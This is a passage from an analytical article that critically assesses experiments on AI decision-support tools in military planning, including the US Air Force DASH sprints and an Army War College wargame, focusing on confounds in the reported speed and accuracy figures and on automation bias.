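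The soldiers had to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were distractions that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions and cite their sources, then five minutes to rate how likely various statements were.

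Participants with AI support could type a question and get an answer with references to the articles. They could also read automatic summaries and see names, places and dates highlighted. Participants without it used the same interface with a keyword search and, instead of summaries, the first words of each paragraph.

Seven experienced military analysts set the ground truth by doing the task with the ordinary search and no time limit, taking an average of three hours and 49 minutes. Governments dispute how the gas was released, so a high score means agreement with these experts, who may be wrong.

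The AI group scored 18.2 points on average and the control group 11.5, a statistically significant difference. The AI group's probability ratings were also somewhat closer to the experts'. On a five-point scale, the average distance was 0.85 with AI support and 1.04 without it.

The tool helped most with questions that had a short factual answer. On questions that needed a longer argument, the AI group's lead was too small to be significant. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as questions become more complex and ambiguous. But two of the three sets of complex questions came at the end, when participants were running out of time, so the order of the questions may explain part of the pattern. With 29 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

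The participants rated how confident they were in their judgements, given the quality of the information. Nitzl and colleagues found that the AI group was no more confident, although its assessments were better. However, the test they report compares how far each group's ratings were from the experts', rather than how high the ratings were. On a three-point scale, participants in both groups combined averaged 2.02 and the experts averaged 2.38.

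In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, access to a chatbot raised people's confidence even though about half its answers were wrong. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the soldiers were cautious because they knew they had not had time to read everything. If so, their caution was reasonable. A commander should not rely on an analyst's confidence to judge whether a tool has improved the analysis.

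The experiment can't show whether the tool saves time, because the AI and control groups both had 30 minutes. The tool's users thought it could save time. Nitzl and colleagues also point out that the experts took nearly four hours and the AI group half an hour, but this is poor evidence of time savings because the experts had no time limit and the control group also had only half an hour.

Nitzl and colleagues did not measure how often the tool was wrong, or whether participants copied its mistakes. They report that the highlighting sometimes labelled people as places, and that three participants who had planned to use it to find relevant articles sensibly gave up for this reason. Errors in a fluent summary are harder to notice than these wrong labels. When the researchers tried other settings for the summaries, the language model added too much knowledge from its training data.

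The two experiments probably had opposite results because the soldiers' tool took over slow searching and reading, while the assistant at the simulated site gave people something extra to read as they tried to watch a map. The soldiers' articles also did not change while they used the tool. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies differed in their participants, tasks and software too.

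### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with its own personnel in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers from several companies and the military build the tools, and battle managers try them out. Most of the published results come from press articles and interviews, which give far less detail than a scientific paper.

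In the first DASH, in April 2025, American and Canadian personnel worked through a combat scenario conventionally, then a similar one with AI tools that suggested actions such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force's initial analysis found that with AI, staff made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions.

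Because the AI scenario came second, practice could explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed. Counting only valid solutions also leaves out how many were invalid. Suppose a staff produced 10 solutions without AI, 8 of them valid, and 40 with AI, 24 valid. The number of valid solutions would have tripled while the valid share fell from 80% to 60%.

The colonel in charge, Christopher Cannon, told reporters that the machines made errors about as often as people. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), he also said that machine support could improve the quality of decisions, but the article gives no figures for quality.

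The task in DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Deb Henley of the Air Force's public affairs staff reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

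Henley also estimates that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The officers saw the tool without this change.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that an algorithm produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the algorithm's plans would have worked. He gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

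The speed figures are inconsistent. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes another official, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying the machines were 16 times as fast. The two officials may have been timing different tools or different parts of the task.

### What the 90%, 97% and 48% figures mean

DASH 3, held in September 2025, produced the most quoted results. Personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom planned complete courses of action, such as an airstrike with its refuelling, reconnaissance and electronic warfare support. They also had to solve less familiar problems, such as protecting a Navy vessel drifting without power.

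The figures in Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, are easy to mix up because two of them describe the machines and sound alike:

| | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | under 1 minute, "up to 90% faster" | about 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best tool | 48% |

The 90% is about speed, and the 97% is the share of workable plans. Only the 97% belongs beside the humans' 48%. (A fall from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%, so the 90% must be rounded down or based on slightly different timings.)

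The 97% also comes from only one of several tools. Henley gives no share for the others, which may have done much worse. The human figure seems to cover all the human plans, so the comparison is between the best software and a typical staff. The article doesn't explain who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

Ohlund qualified the results further in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People and machines received the same briefing material, about 20 pages of guidance and data on weapons. But the company behind the best tool had prepared this material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. Nobody seems to have done the same for the human planners, so part of the tool's advantage may have come from this preparation.

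The human planners also had an unusually hard task. The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and limited them to an hour. Most knew air operations but not the other fields involved, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Because the event was unclassified, they worked with approximations of their usual networks and data. According to Ohlund, people often forgot or misremembered the new information. If the staff had been doing familiar work, probably more than 48% of their plans would have been workable, though there is no way to tell how many more.

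The simulation mostly left out weather, and organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The results are therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the sort of mistake Claude described in DASH 2. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail because it overlooks something.

Software that can turn prepared data into workable plans in under a minute would still be useful to any headquarters, and the speed advantage is far too large for these qualifications to explain. But the gap between 97% and 48% is a poor estimate of how much better AI plans would be in ordinary staff work.

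### Good plans and good decisions

The 97% figure applies to the machine's plans before anyone had decided what to do with them. An officer using the same tool might pick one of the few bad plans, reject good ones, or choose a workable plan when a much better one was available.

The people who would check the AI's plans wrote plans that worked only 48% of the time. Spotting a flaw in a plan may be easier than writing a good one, but the DASH 3 figures don't measure how well these people spotted flaws.

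In an invented example, officers review 100 machine-generated plans, each for a different problem. They reject two-thirds of the unworkable plans and a tenth of the workable ones. They replace each rejected plan with one of their own, and 48% of these replacements work.

| | Prepared data | Messy data |
|---|---|---|
| Workable machine plans | 97 | 60 |
| Workable plans after human review | 93 | 70 |

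With clean, prepared data, the officers' review makes the results slightly worse, because they reject about ten good plans to remove two bad ones. With messy data, the same officers raise the number of workable plans by ten. An exercise that always uses clean data can make human checking look like a waste of time, even though checking may be very valuable in a war, when the data is unlikely to be so clean.

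Checking also uses some of the time that the machine saves. In DASH 2, the algorithm produced ten plans almost instantly, while people needed 16 minutes to produce three. Checking all ten would take an officer longer than 16 minutes if each took more than about 95 seconds. Two of the companies' tools produced about 300 solutions per problem. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, so officers would in practice have to rely on the software's ranking.

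The final tests in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, and a research unit collected data on their performance and workload. But Henley's article mostly gives figures for the software's output. It reports that AI can speed up decisions, but not how often people using the tools chose a valid option.

Some participants in DASH 3 became less sceptical of the tools as they used them. One American lieutenant called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She evidently treated them as drafts, which is sensible with a tool that makes mistakes, but her comment doesn't show whether she and her colleagues found the drafts' faults.

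A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that checking AI output will get harder as models improve, because more coherent writing can hide a weak assumption. It also points out that quickly reviewing a finished plan is a different task from building one. An officer who builds a plan has to look up the fuel and distances, while a reviewer can skip this if the plan reads well.

### Several tools in a chain

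*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes MASH, a May 2026 Air Force experiment in which military personnel used together several tools that different companies had built. One tool recommended ways to deal with a target, another ranked the available weapons or other capabilities, and a third added the supporting forces.

Errors can accumulate when tools are chained. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. An officer who sees only the finished plan may also struggle to tell where a mistake came from. Henley does not report how accurate the tools were, separately or together.

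An Air Force captain said that a week earlier his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. He credited the tool, but the team had also had a week of practice, and the developers had been changing the software in response to comments. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

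The latest DASH experiment is harder still to assess, because Henley's article on it has no figures for workload, decision time or the quality of plans. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Elizabeth Frost, a scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, as saying that a well-designed combination of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Frost may be right about well-designed tools, but the CAE assistant made people feel more rushed, so designers need to test whether each tool has this benefit.

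Ohlund also says future experiments will include ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. These would be closer to real command but harder to score, because judges could reasonably disagree about which decisions were right.

### A flawed plan in an officers' wargame

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes what happened when a team of officers received a bad plan from a working AI system. At the US Army War College in July 2025, students on a course for army staff officers played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

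At first, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions. Its plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. About 30 minutes into play, the team realised that the plan could not work. One member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the officers anchored on the plan, staying too close to the first proposal they saw. They write that this delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game. The member's remark is an example of automation bias, since the member defended the machine's answer after the team had found the fault.

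This is still one remark by one person in one team, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The researchers did not plant the flaw, and they do not report giving the same plan to another team under a human planner's name. A team that received a bad plan from a respected colleague might have taken just as long to drop it. The officers did find the problem, so the harm from relying on the machine was the delay, but nobody measured how quickly they would have reached a sound plan without it.

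Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting AI, and that training show them how the models fail. The first recommendation has a drawback, because research described earlier suggests that people who commit to an answer first can become less willing to accept good advice.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Donovan. They did not simply adopt Donovan's first recommendation, and their final proposal was much less aggressive. But neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

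Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the omission to how language models work, arguing that a model can't raise an issue that nothing in its inputs suggests. One exercise can't support a claim that general, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. Taiwan might have come up with a different model or a broader question. The case shows that researchers who check only whether each recommendation is correct can miss an important failure, because an accurate plan can still leave out the issue that matters most. Here it took an experienced facilitator to notice the omission.
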